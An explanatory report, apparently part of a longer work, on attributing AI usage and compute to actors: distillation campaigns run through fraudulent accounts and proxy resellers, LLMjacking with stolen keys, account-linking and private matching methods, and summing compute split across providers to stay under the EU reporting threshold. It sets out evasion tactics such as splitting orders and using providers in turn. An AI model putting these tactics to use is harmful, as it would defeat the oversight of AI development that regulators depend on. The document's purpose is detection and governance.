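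| Attestation of the whole service | Yes, if the customer knows the right hash | Yes, if the protected software generates and counts the tokens | Yes, if it signs a hash of the prompt and answer | Only that the statement is newer than the customer's random number | Only the credential |

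## Linking accounts, resellers and stolen credentials to one actor

Recomputing an answer can confirm which model produced it, but the record identifies the user only by an API key and an account. One organisation can spread its work over thousands of accounts in invented names so that none of them looks important. A thief can run everything through a real customer's account, so the use is recorded under the victim's name. Providers reported large-scale cases of both in 2026.

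### The distillation campaigns

To distil a model, a developer sends it many tasks, saves the answers and trains another model to imitate them. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Most leading developers forbid others to do it without permission, as Liu (2026) notes in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total of more than 16 million averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a developer with a busy coding agent could easily reach.

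According to Anthropic, the companies got their access from proxy services, which resell Claude and other models in places where the developers don't sell them. A proxy service spreads its traffic over many accounts, some on Anthropic's own API and some on other companies' clouds, and replaces any account that gets banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The accounts on other clouds are harder for Anthropic to find. If they were on Bedrock, for example, Anthropic couldn't see the logs and would presumably have needed AWS's help.

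Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using these signals:

| Signal | What Anthropic reported | What it could link |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods | Accounts to each other |
| Timing | The same accounts sent synchronised traffic | Accounts to each other |
| Prompts | Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts | Accounts to each other and to a purpose |
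| Network addresses and infrastructure | Addresses and other technical details matched | Accounts to each other, to a proxy service or to a lab |
| Request metadata | It led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | Accounts to an organisation |
| Events outside the logs | The timing of MiniMax's traffic fitted its public product plans | Accounts to an organisation |
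| Other companies | In some cases, unnamed partners saw the same actors on their own platforms | Supports either kind of link |

The first three rows could show that one operator was behind many accounts, but that operator might only be the proxy service. The case against the labs depends mostly on the metadata, and Anthropic didn't explain what it contained. An employee's user name that kept appearing in file paths sent automatically by the coding tool, for example, would be stronger evidence than a field the sender could fill in freely.

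Outsiders have been able to check very little of this. Anthropic's February post gives totals, one approximate prompt and conclusions, but no account identifiers, network addresses or log extracts. Other developers, which have the same commercial interest as Anthropic, have made similar complaints. Liu reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a memo to a congressional committee, and The Hacker News reports that Google had disrupted attempts that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract Gemini's reasoning.

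The NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusation in September. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets. The agencies say the companies divided their requests among providers so that no single provider would detect them. Anthropic's accusation now has more support than it did in February, but that support may not be fully independent, because Anthropic shares its technical indicators with the authorities.

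The accused companies have said almost nothing in public. None of the three had responded to the February claims when TechInformed published. After the September advisory, Moonshot declined to comment to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply. China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Even if the ministry is right about the technique, that doesn't establish who controlled the accounts.

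### Later campaigns and relayed customers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. Five of them are also on the US agencies' list, and the other two are Xiaomi and SenseTime. StepFun is only on the agencies' list. The largest campaign, attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

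Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June, in a letter to two US senators. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* puts the letter's figures at almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September account describes two main pools, one with nearly 5,000 accounts. It is unclear how these pools relate to the 25,000 accounts in the letter.

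The figures show why a per-account usage limit would catch only some campaigns. The last column below assumes that every account was active throughout the period.

| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relay of its customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
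| Alibaba, from the June letter | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | 45 days | About 26 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba at its peak | Over 3,500 | Almost 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |

A limit of 200 exchanges a day might have stopped Zhipu, but it would also have stopped many honest developers, and Moonshot's relay would have stayed far below it.

Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded some requests for its own Kimi models to Claude and showed the answers to customers, who thought Kimi had written them. It says DeepSeek did the same with some of its customers. If so, the people who wrote these prompts did not know that Anthropic would receive them. An investigator who traced such a request to the account would find a false identity, and if they went on to trace it to its author, they could blame someone who had never chosen to use Claude. Outside customers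 could have tested Anthropic's claim during the relaying by using the methods for detecting a substituted model.

Proxy services also put several actors behind one account. Anthropic investigated an account used for a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. These customers had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and one of them had spent about an hour on the application. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so linking accounts by their proxy service would have treated three competitors as one actor.

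Anthropic says that SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude that SenseTime had bought from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' traffic. Account linking cannot detect such purchases, because the buyer doesn't need a Claude account.

### When the bill names a victim

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and use AI models at the victims' expense. The provider treats the criminals' calls as ordinary usage and charges the customer, as Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) explains.

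Mandiant, Google's incident response business, dealt with several of these cases in 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases and reached $1 million in others before the attackers lost access. In one case, a criminal used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, or about 17 a second, at a cost of nearly $1 million.

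Those keys supplied Jet Night, a service that sells "unlimited" access to leading models for about $60 a month. Comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250, and Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys. At least three parties who did not appear on the victim's bill were therefore involved in the usage: the thief, the people who ran Jet Night and the subscribers who wrote the prompts.

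The bill alone can't separate them from the owner, but the thieves often changed settings in the victim's cloud account, and such changes leave records of their own:

- One group tried to create more API keys and turn on new AI services, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.
- Another attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts, which are identities for programs instead of people, to get around usage limits. The same attacker checked the billing page to see how much the victim was being charged.
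- In a case from Google's September report, the attacker created a service account with editing rights, exported its key, opened the firewall and asked for a larger allowance of AI chips, as ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes.
- Others hid behind names that looked internal. Help Net Security mentions a web domain that resembled one of the victim's own machines and a backdoor account disguised as a tool for reducing bills.

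The owner can compare each of these events with what its staff did. If nobody at the company asked for more chips on Tuesday night, the request came from someone else. The investigator can look for model calls that came from the same network address or used keys created that night. She needs both the cloud account's administrative log and the usage log to do this.

A thief who only copies a key and uses it moderately leaves none of these traces. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. In a case from Anthropic's September report, criminals used one company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Even if the retailer had complained to Anthropic with good evidence, its complaint could have led investigators to the company whose key was stolen, which was also a victim.

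### How a provider links accounts

Anthropic hasn't published its linking method in detail. A provider such as Corbel, the fictional developer, could use a fairly standard method from fraud detection.

It starts by collecting details that accounts might share, such as a payment card, a network address, the wording of a prompt or the times at which they are active. Rare details should count for more than common ones. If Corbel has *N* accounts and *n* of them share a detail, a simple weight is

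w = log₂(N / n)

With 10 million accounts, the weights could look like this:

| Shared detail | Accounts that have it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One virtual payment card | 5 | 20.9 |
| An unusual prompt template | 300 | 15.0 |
| The address of a popular VPN, a service that hides a user's own address | 40,000 | 8.0 |
| Country given at sign-up | 2,000,000 | 2.3 |

Corbel's program adds up the weights for each pair of accounts and links the pair if the total is above, say, 20. Two accounts that share a card would be linked. Two that share a prompt template and a VPN would also be linked, with a total of 23.0, but two that share only a VPN and a country would not.

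The result is a graph in which each account is a point and each link is a line. A clustering program finds groups of accounts with many links among themselves and few to other accounts. Accounts A and C can be in the same group even if they share nothing directly, because A shares a card with B, and B shares a template and a VPN with C. This helps find an operator who changes one detail at a time. Clustering can also join two innocent groups through a single bad link, so the program should separate groups connected by only one or two links.

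People have to review the groups, because honest businesses can look like proxy services. Suppose Northlight, the firm that makes the rebooking assistant, opens a separate Corbel account for each of its twelve freight-company clients. The accounts would share a payment card, server address and prompt template, and would be busy at the same hours. The program would correctly group them under one operator, but a reviewer would need only a few minutes to find out that Northlight is a software firm with twelve clients.

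The reviewer should record three findings separately, with her confidence in each: that one operator runs the accounts, that the operator resells access, and that a particular organisation sent some of the requests. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) says that a single fixed prompt let Anthropic attribute all of Alibaba's activity to one coordinated effort. A shared prompt is good evidence of coordination, but Anthropic would have needed other evidence to show that the effort was Alibaba's.

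If Corbel bans accounts one at a time, the operator can see which ones Corbel noticed and replace them. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them individually. This didn't fully work against Alibaba, which quickly moved its traffic to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first.

### Why an accurate rule can be wrong most of the time

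Suppose 20,000 of Corbel's 10 million accounts belong to one proxy network. Corbel has a rule that flags 95 per cent of the network's accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others.

| | Accounts | Flagged by one rule | Flagged by two independent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the network | 20,000 | 19,000 | 18,050 |
| Not in the network | 9,980,000 | 49,900 | About 250 |
| Share of flags that are right | | 28% | 99% |

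The rule is right only 28 per cent of the time, because there are 499 other accounts for every one in the network and even a small error rate produces a lot of mistakes. The same result follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a flagged account belongs to the network are the odds before the flag, multiplied by how much likelier the rule is to flag a network account than any other:

(1 / 499) × (0.95 / 0.005) ≈ 0.38

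Odds of 0.38 to 1 are a probability of 28 per cent. Requiring a second, independent signal with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 190 again, to about 72 to 1, or 99 per cent. But Corbel then misses nearly 2,000 of the network's accounts instead of 1,000.

Signals are rarely independent, however. Suppose one rule looks for VPN addresses and the other for accounts whose payment country differs from their network address. An honest engineer who works through a VPN abroad will set off both. The second rule then does much less to clear the people whom the first one wrongly flagged:

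| Share of the first rule's false alarms that the second also flags | Innocent accounts flagged by both | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | About 250 | 99% |
| 5% | 2,495 | 88% |
| 20% | 9,980 | 64% |
| 40% | 19,960 | 47% |

At 40 per cent, more than half of the accounts that both rules flag are innocent. Corbel can't work out this overlap from the error rate of each rule alone. It would need people to investigate a random sample of the accounts that both rules flagged and count the mistakes. Signals from different sources, such as a payment record and the wording of prompts, are the most useful, but a proxy operator who notices what Corbel is checking can change either.

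### Matching suspects across providers

If the network splits its requests among five providers, each may see too little to notice it. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and the authorities. According to PC Gamer, the White House offered in April 2026 to help US AI companies coordinate and to tell them what it knew about distillation campaigns.

In the simplest arrangement, two companies exchange lists of suspicious addresses, domains and prompt patterns. This is quick, and each can ask the other how it reached its conclusions. But it gets unwieldy with more companies, since the 67 providers on OpenRouter's list would need 2,211 separate relationships to all deal directly with one another. Small resellers would probably be left out.

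An industry body could collect everyone's reports and share them with all members under common rules. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could host this. Finance has a comparable proposal. The Legal 500's *When Sanctions Evasion Becomes An AML Problem* (2026) describes a Russia-linked payment network that puts intermediaries' names on documents so that a bank never sees the real customer. The US Treasury's financial crime unit has proposed giving banks lists of those intermediaries through a secure portal. For AI, the obvious risk is that one member's mistake would reach every provider at once.

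Companies could also compare their lists without showing them to each other. Exchanging plain hashes of payment card numbers would not hide the numbers, because they are as easy to guess as Halden's container numbers. If the issuer's 8-digit code is known and the last digit is a check digit, only seven of the 16 digits are left to try.

Private set intersection avoids this by giving each company a secret number. In a simple version, Corbel has secret *a*, Velden, the fictional cloud platform, has secret *b*, and both use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out the exponent:

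1. For each card *x* on its list, Corbel sends H(x)ᵃ to Velden, which raises it to the power *b* and returns H(x)ᵃᵇ.
2. For each card *y* on its list, Velden sends H(y)ᵇ to Corbel, which raises it to the power *a* and gets H(y)ᵇᵃ.
3. Corbel compares the two sets. If x and y are the same card, the results are equal.

Corbel learns which of its cards are on Velden's list and how long that list is, but can't read the rest. It can't test guesses on its own computer either, because each test requires Velden's secret. It could still add guesses to the list it submits, so Velden should limit how many entries Corbel can submit.

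| | Two companies exchange lists | Industry body | Private matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company reveals | Its indicators, to one partner | Its indicators, to all members | Only the matches and the size of its list |
| What it does well | Lets investigators discuss a case | Reaches small providers | Protects customers who aren't on both lists |
| What it does badly | Leaves out companies without a partner | Spreads mistakes quickly | Finds only exact matches |

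Finding only exact matches is a serious limitation because an operator could easily use different email addresses and cards at each provider. Anthropic says that Alibaba's accounts used disposable email addresses and virtual cards. Prompt patterns are harder to change, but also harder to match privately because a small edit produces an unrelated hash.

A match also needs interpretation. If a stolen card appears on both lists, its owner is a victim in both cases, not the actor. Two companies' suspicions count as independent evidence only if neither is based on the other. If Corbel flags an account because Velden did, Corbel's flag doesn't confirm Velden's.

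### Agent identifiers and signed delegation

Linking accounts after the fact would be less necessary if each request came with proof of who authorised it. A credential that names both the person and the agent could provide this proof, as long as every company in the Halden chain passed it on.

Halden could sign a delegation when its dispatcher starts the rebooking job:

D = Sign_Halden(dispatcher's pseudonym, agent's public key, task, spending limit, expiry)

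The agent then signs each request with its own private key:

q = Sign_agent(fingerprint of the request, time, D)

Northlight and any gateway pass both on unchanged. Corbel checks that Halden signed D, that q was signed with the key named in D, and that the agent is within its limit. If the agent hands part of the job to a helper, it signs a further delegation that names the helper's key and sets a narrower task, a lower limit or an earlier expiry. Corbel can follow the signatures from the helper back to the dispatcher's pseudonym, and only Halden needs to know the name behind it.

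This would be a big improvement over an API key. A thief would need the agent's private key, and if that key is stored in protected hardware, he would have to control the machine. The spending limit would also cap the damage. At roughly $2 per call, as in the Jet Night case, a $50 limit would have stopped the thief after about 25 calls instead of 500,000.

Signed delegation is much less effective against a proxy service, which can invent 20,000 companies as easily as 20,000 accounts and give each a valid key. Someone has to check that Halden exists, as with identity checks for large compute customers. A real company can also sign requests that others wrote. If Moonshot had signed the requests it relayed, the signatures would have correctly identified Moonshot but not the Kimi customers who wrote the requests.

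Providers could also use the credential to track the dispatcher. If she had the same pseudonym at every provider, they could together reconstruct most of her working day. Halden could give her a different pseudonym at each provider and keep the list that connects them, but providers could then no longer use the pseudonyms to find one person across several services.

### Privacy, competition and wrongful suspicion

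Account linking can expose people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic learned enough from the relayed requests to describe one user's surveillance footage from Chengdu and to find live passwords for a Russian government database, though the people involved had never agreed to deal with Anthropic. Providers can reduce this intrusion by sharing addresses, card fingerprints and hashes instead of prompts, and by deleting indicators after a fixed period. They can't avoid it completely, because detecting signals such as a repeated prompt requires keeping the text for a while.

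Competition is a harder problem, because distillation harms the provider commercially whether or not it endangers anyone else. The companies on the suspect list are Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic used its February findings to argue for US restrictions on chip exports. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Tian isn't neutral either, given his former employer, but a shared blacklist could keep out a rival that had only been accused. An agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could also break competition law.

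A reasonable compromise is for providers to share a list of fraud evidence, such as stolen cards and keys, and decide separately how to respond. An outside auditor could check whether providers were using the list against rivals. Suspected distillation by a company that pays under its own name would stay off the list and remain a contract dispute between that company and its provider.

Mistakes are most likely to harm people whose ordinary behaviour looks evasive, such as engineers who travel, researchers who use a VPN for safety, and customers of small resellers. With the single rule above, Corbel would wrongly suspect 49,900 accounts. A provider that judges requests instead of accounts also makes a large number of errors. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its anti-distillation classifiers could block harmless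 requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. For a provider with a billion requests a day, that could still mean several hundred thousand harmless requests blocked daily.

Providers can match the consequences of a flag to the strength of the evidence. Anthropic can ask the holders of suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those who fail. This is better than banning them immediately, but it still excludes honest people who have no accepted document or don't want to hand one over. Corbel could start with a lower usage limit, tell the customer why, and have someone who wasn't involved in the original decision hear the appeal. If Corbel has passed the customer's name to other providers, it also has to send them any correction, so it needs a record of who received the accusation.

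## Adding up compute bought from several providers

Providers link accounts to find a customer who spreads model calls over many names. A company that wants to train its own model can spread a purchase of chips in the same way, so that no seller sees how large the training run is. Governments care about the size because training computation roughly indicates how capable a model may be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then notify the European Commission.

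### From a bill to an estimate in FLOP

A bill for rented chips lists the type of chip, the number and the hours. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a compute provider can convert these figures into a total number of operations without looking at the customer's code or data:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

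Suppose Brack, a fictional AI developer, rents 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. The bill is for 7.2 million chip-hours, or $18 million at an assumed $2.50 each. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 30 days contain 2,592,000 seconds. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is

10,000 × 2,592,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

At 20 per cent, the total is 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the EU threshold. The other total is just over the threshold, although Brack pays the same in both cases.

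A chip's speed is uncertain as well as its utilisation, because the same chip can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for part of their training. Specialists' rules of thumb can also be quite inaccurate. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. At 989 trillion operations a second per chip, that many H100s would do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so about 38,000 would be enough.

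The bill also covers design experiments and repeats of failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that a project can use two to four times as much compute as the final training run. If Brack bought 10^25 FLOP in total, the finished model may account for only a quarter to a half of that. A customer's total is therefore an upper limit on the size of any one run, and a provider that wants a better estimate has to measure what the chips did.

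### One order, three providers

Suppose Brack doesn't want to be noticed. It still rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, but splits the order among three companies: Velden, the fictional cloud platform, and two others, Osmer and Kestle.

| Provider | Chips | Compute at 40% utilisation | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velden | 4,000 | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 41% |
| Osmer | 3,500 | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 36% |
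| Kestle | 2,500 | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 26% |
| **Together** | **10,000** | **1.03 × 10^25 FLOP** | **103%** |

None of the three providers sees even half of the threshold. Brack's legal duty hasn't changed, because the EU counts all the compute used to train the model, wherever it came from. But if Brack says nothing, no provider can tell from its own records that the model crossed the threshold.

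Splitting compute purchases among providers to stay below a reporting threshold resembles what banks call structuring. When US banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers broke large sums into smaller ones.

Splitting a training run across providers is harder than splitting cash, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and links between data centres are slower than links inside one. The traffic could also expose Brack. Heim and colleagues note that providers already meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. A large training run normally communicates little with the outside, so heavy, regular traffic to another company's data centre would suggest that the two data centres were working on the same job.

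Brack could avoid that by using the providers in turn. It could train on 10,000 chips at Velden for ten days, save the partly trained model, and continue training it at Osmer and then at Kestle. Each provider would see only 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and no unusual traffic during the work. For this reason, Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. A provider that did so would know on the first day that a customer with 10,000 connected chips could pass the threshold within a month.

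They also argue that a well-placed threshold makes splitting impractical. If the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. This argument was more persuasive for the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which they were discussing in 2024, than it is for the EU's. Brack needs only three providers because its run is barely over the threshold. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,500 H100s, or roughly 3,000 at each of 11 providers. The engineering would be difficult, but an order for 3,000 chips is not extraordinary.

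### What a compute provider already knows

Heim and colleagues compared the privacy policies of large and small compute providers and interviewed six of them. The table shows which data the providers hold and how far a customer could disguise it.

| Data | Examples | Do providers have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, network addresses | Yes | Much of it |
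| Hardware on the bill | Number and arrangement of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Measurements inside each server | How busy the chips' cores and memory are | Some do | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | The provider can't normally look |

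The amount of hardware a customer had is the hardest data to falsify, and the customer's identity is the easiest. This is a problem when adding up orders placed with several providers, because the total depends on knowing which orders came from the same customer.

In one set of experiments that Heim and colleagues cite, classifiers used measurements from inside the servers to distinguish among AI workloads of ten designs with 95 per cent accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and a regulator would receive many false reports at a 5 per cent error rate. Training has also become harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, so parts of a training run look like ordinary use.

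Even with a perfect classifier, Velden could tell only that Brack was training a model on 4,000 chips, not that Osmer's 3,500 chips were training the same one.

### Checking who the customer is

Egan and Heim's answer to the identity problem comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules oblige a bank to find out who its clients are. They propose that the US government require the same of compute providers, but only for customers near a compute threshold. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

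1. The provider converts each customer's chip-hours into a running total of operations.
2. Its system gives warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
3. Before crossing the threshold, the customer identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, the people who control it or own at least 25 per cent. The provider checks the answers against government registers.
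4. The customer explains in general terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it.
5. The provider reports customers that fit a high-risk profile to the government, and keeps a record of whom it accepted and refused.
6. If a customer reaches the threshold without passing the checks, the provider cuts off its access.

Egan and Heim expect the burden to be small. An order for thousands of chips usually involves negotiations with a sales team, so the provider knows about it in advance. They also expect most customers to fall far below or well above the threshold. Bank checks cost much more, an estimated $40.7 billion for US financial institutions in 2022, but banks have to check nearly everyone.

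The banking precedent also suggests that the rules need penalties. Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored their reporting duty from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. The penalty also led more customers to evade the rules.

The scheme would catch Brack if Brack placed a single order. If it split the purchase into three, the largest order would be 41 per cent of the EU threshold, too small to trigger the first warning. Egan and Heim recognise this problem and want providers to share information about customers who divide their purchases among them.

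### What it takes to add the orders together

Suppose a regulator can see the three contracts. They may not all name Brack:

| Provider | Customer on the contract | Chips on the contract | Chips that Brack uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velden | Brack | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Osmer | Lorne, a company that Brack's founder owns | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Kestle | Pell, a reseller | 6,000 | 2,500 |

A search for Brack finds 4,000 chips. To find Lorne's 3,500, the regulator needs Lorne's ownership records, and the 25 per cent rule may not be enough. If Brack's five founders each owned a fifth of Lorne, none would count as an owner under that rule, and the regulator would have to show that one of them controlled Lorne.

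Resold capacity can cause the regulator to undercount or overcount compute. If Pell doesn't name its customers, the regulator will either miss Brack's 2,500 chips or attribute all 6,000 to Pell. If Pell reports as a provider and Kestle reports the same chips, the regulator may count them twice. Each contract therefore needs an identifier that the reseller passes on, so that the regulator can subtract Pell's sales from Kestle's total.

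The companies also have to use the same assumptions. If Osmer assumes 20 per cent utilisation and the others assume 40, the three estimates add up to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and Brack appears to be under the threshold. It would be safer for providers to report the chip type, hours and dates, and for the regulator to convert these figures to FLOP once.

Providers would rather not show each other their sales. The private matching described for suspicious accounts could tell them that they have a customer in common, but not how much it has bought in total. A related technique lets them add figures without revealing them. Each provider splits its figure into random pieces that add up to the right number, keeps one piece and gives the others away. In units of 10^23 FLOP, the sum could look like this:

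| Provider | True figure | Piece for Velden | Piece for Osmer | Piece for Kestle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velden | 41 | 12 | 70 | −41 |
| Osmer | 36 | 55 | −30 | 11 |
| Kestle | 26 | −20 | 8 | 38 |
| **Each column's sum** | | **47** | **48** | **8** |

Each provider adds up the pieces it holds and publishes only that sum. The three sums add up to 103, or 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, and nobody has disclosed an individual order. A real system would draw the pieces from an enormous range of numbers, so that a single piece reveals nothing about the original number. Two providers who shared their figures could still work out the third's by subtracting their own from the total, and a provider that entered a false number would make the total wrong.

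Competition law may also be an obstacle, because Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust rules may restrict what competitors can tell each other about customers. They find it encouraging that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem, and they recommend similar guidance for compute. Providers would avoid much of the difficulty by sending the figures to a regulator instead of to each other.

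### Compute accounting

Adding up orders shows how much compute Brack could have used. Compute accounting is meant to establish what Brack used it for, by checking whether the declared work explains everything the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work between states that don't trust each other. It is a RAND working paper that has not yet been formally peer reviewed, and it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

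The procedure has four steps:

1. Establish the facility's total capacity by counting the chips, confirming their speed and measuring how long they ran.
2. Collect a declaration of every large workload, with the model, data and code, or fingerprints of them.
3. Repeat random parts of the declared work on trusted chips, to check that it is real.
4. Subtract the confirmed work from the total and examine what is left.

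The third step prevents padding. Without it, Brack could hide a secret training run by declaring a fictitious one of the same size. The developer saves its model at regular points during training. The verifier picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved point to the next with the declared data, and compares the result with the developer's saved version, allowing for small rounding differences. A developer might forge saved points that pass this comparison, so Baker and colleagues say that verifiers need further tests to detect forgeries.

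Repeating the work takes a lot of compute. If 5 per cent of the intervals are false, a verifier has to check about 60 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval. If a 10^25 FLOP run is divided into 1,000 equal intervals, checking 60 means repeating 6 per cent of the run, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That would take 500 H100s about five weeks at 40 per cent utilisation.

The last step depends on counting the same thing on both sides. Suppose Brack declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, correctly counting only the calculations the model needed, but the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. A training program runs data forward through the model and then works backwards to adjust it, using intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing those results takes a lot of memory, so programs often discard them and recompute them when needed. Repeating the entire forward pass once adds about a third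 to the work, here 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The other 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP came from training steps that Brack repeated after crashes.

Suppose the facility has 10,000 chips and the accounting period is 60 days. The full account could look like this:

| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| **Operations the chips carried out, estimated from measurements** | **2.00 × 10^25** |
| Declared training run | −1.00 × 10^25 |
| Intermediate results computed again | −0.33 × 10^25 |
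| Training steps repeated after crashes | −0.17 × 10^25 |
| Declared experiments and requests from users | −0.35 × 10^25 |
| **Unexplained** | **0.15 × 10^25** |

A verifier who ignored recomputation would find another 5 × 10^24 FLOP missing and might accuse Brack of training a second model. But if she accepted recomputation as the explanation without checking, she could miss a real second model. When she repeats her sample, she should count the operations the hardware performs as well as those the model needs, and compare the claimed crashes with the maintenance records. Baker and colleagues also suggest a stricter rule limiting how much a developer may recompute, but this would make training considerably less efficient.

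Whether the unexplained 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP matters depends on the accuracy of the first line. If that measurement could be wrong by 10 per cent either way, the error is 2 × 10^24 FLOP and could account for the whole remainder. At 5 per cent, the remainder would be larger than the error. But in a facility ten times as large, a 5 per cent error is 10^25 FLOP, enough to hide a complete training run at the EU threshold.

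Accounting at this scale can expose a hidden training run or a very large hidden service, but not one customer's attack planning. Corbel left 10,000 requests from Tarn out of its log. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If Tarn's requests averaged 2,300 tokens, like Northlight's, they needed about 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP in total, which an H100 could do in a little over three hours at 40 per cent utilisation. No meter in a data centre with thousands of chips would detect so little extra use.

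### Chip-hours, sensors and metering on the chip

The verifier can estimate the first line of the account in several ways, which differ in accuracy and in whom she has to trust.

The simplest method is to count chip-hours. The 10,000 chips had 14.4 million chip-hours in 60 days, with a theoretical maximum of 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier then has to assume a utilisation rate. Baker and colleagues say developers commonly achieve around 50 per cent in training, which would give 2.6 × 10^25. Brack's declared work, not counting recomputation, was 1.35 × 10^25. The gap between these last two figures is larger than the EU threshold, although most of it is ordinary inefficiency. If the verifier assumes a low rate, a developer could hide a training run, but a high rate would make honest, inefficient developers appear to be hiding one. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical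 help to reach the assumed rate.

Power sensors come closer to the work itself, because a busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one. In simplified form,

operations = energy × operations per joule

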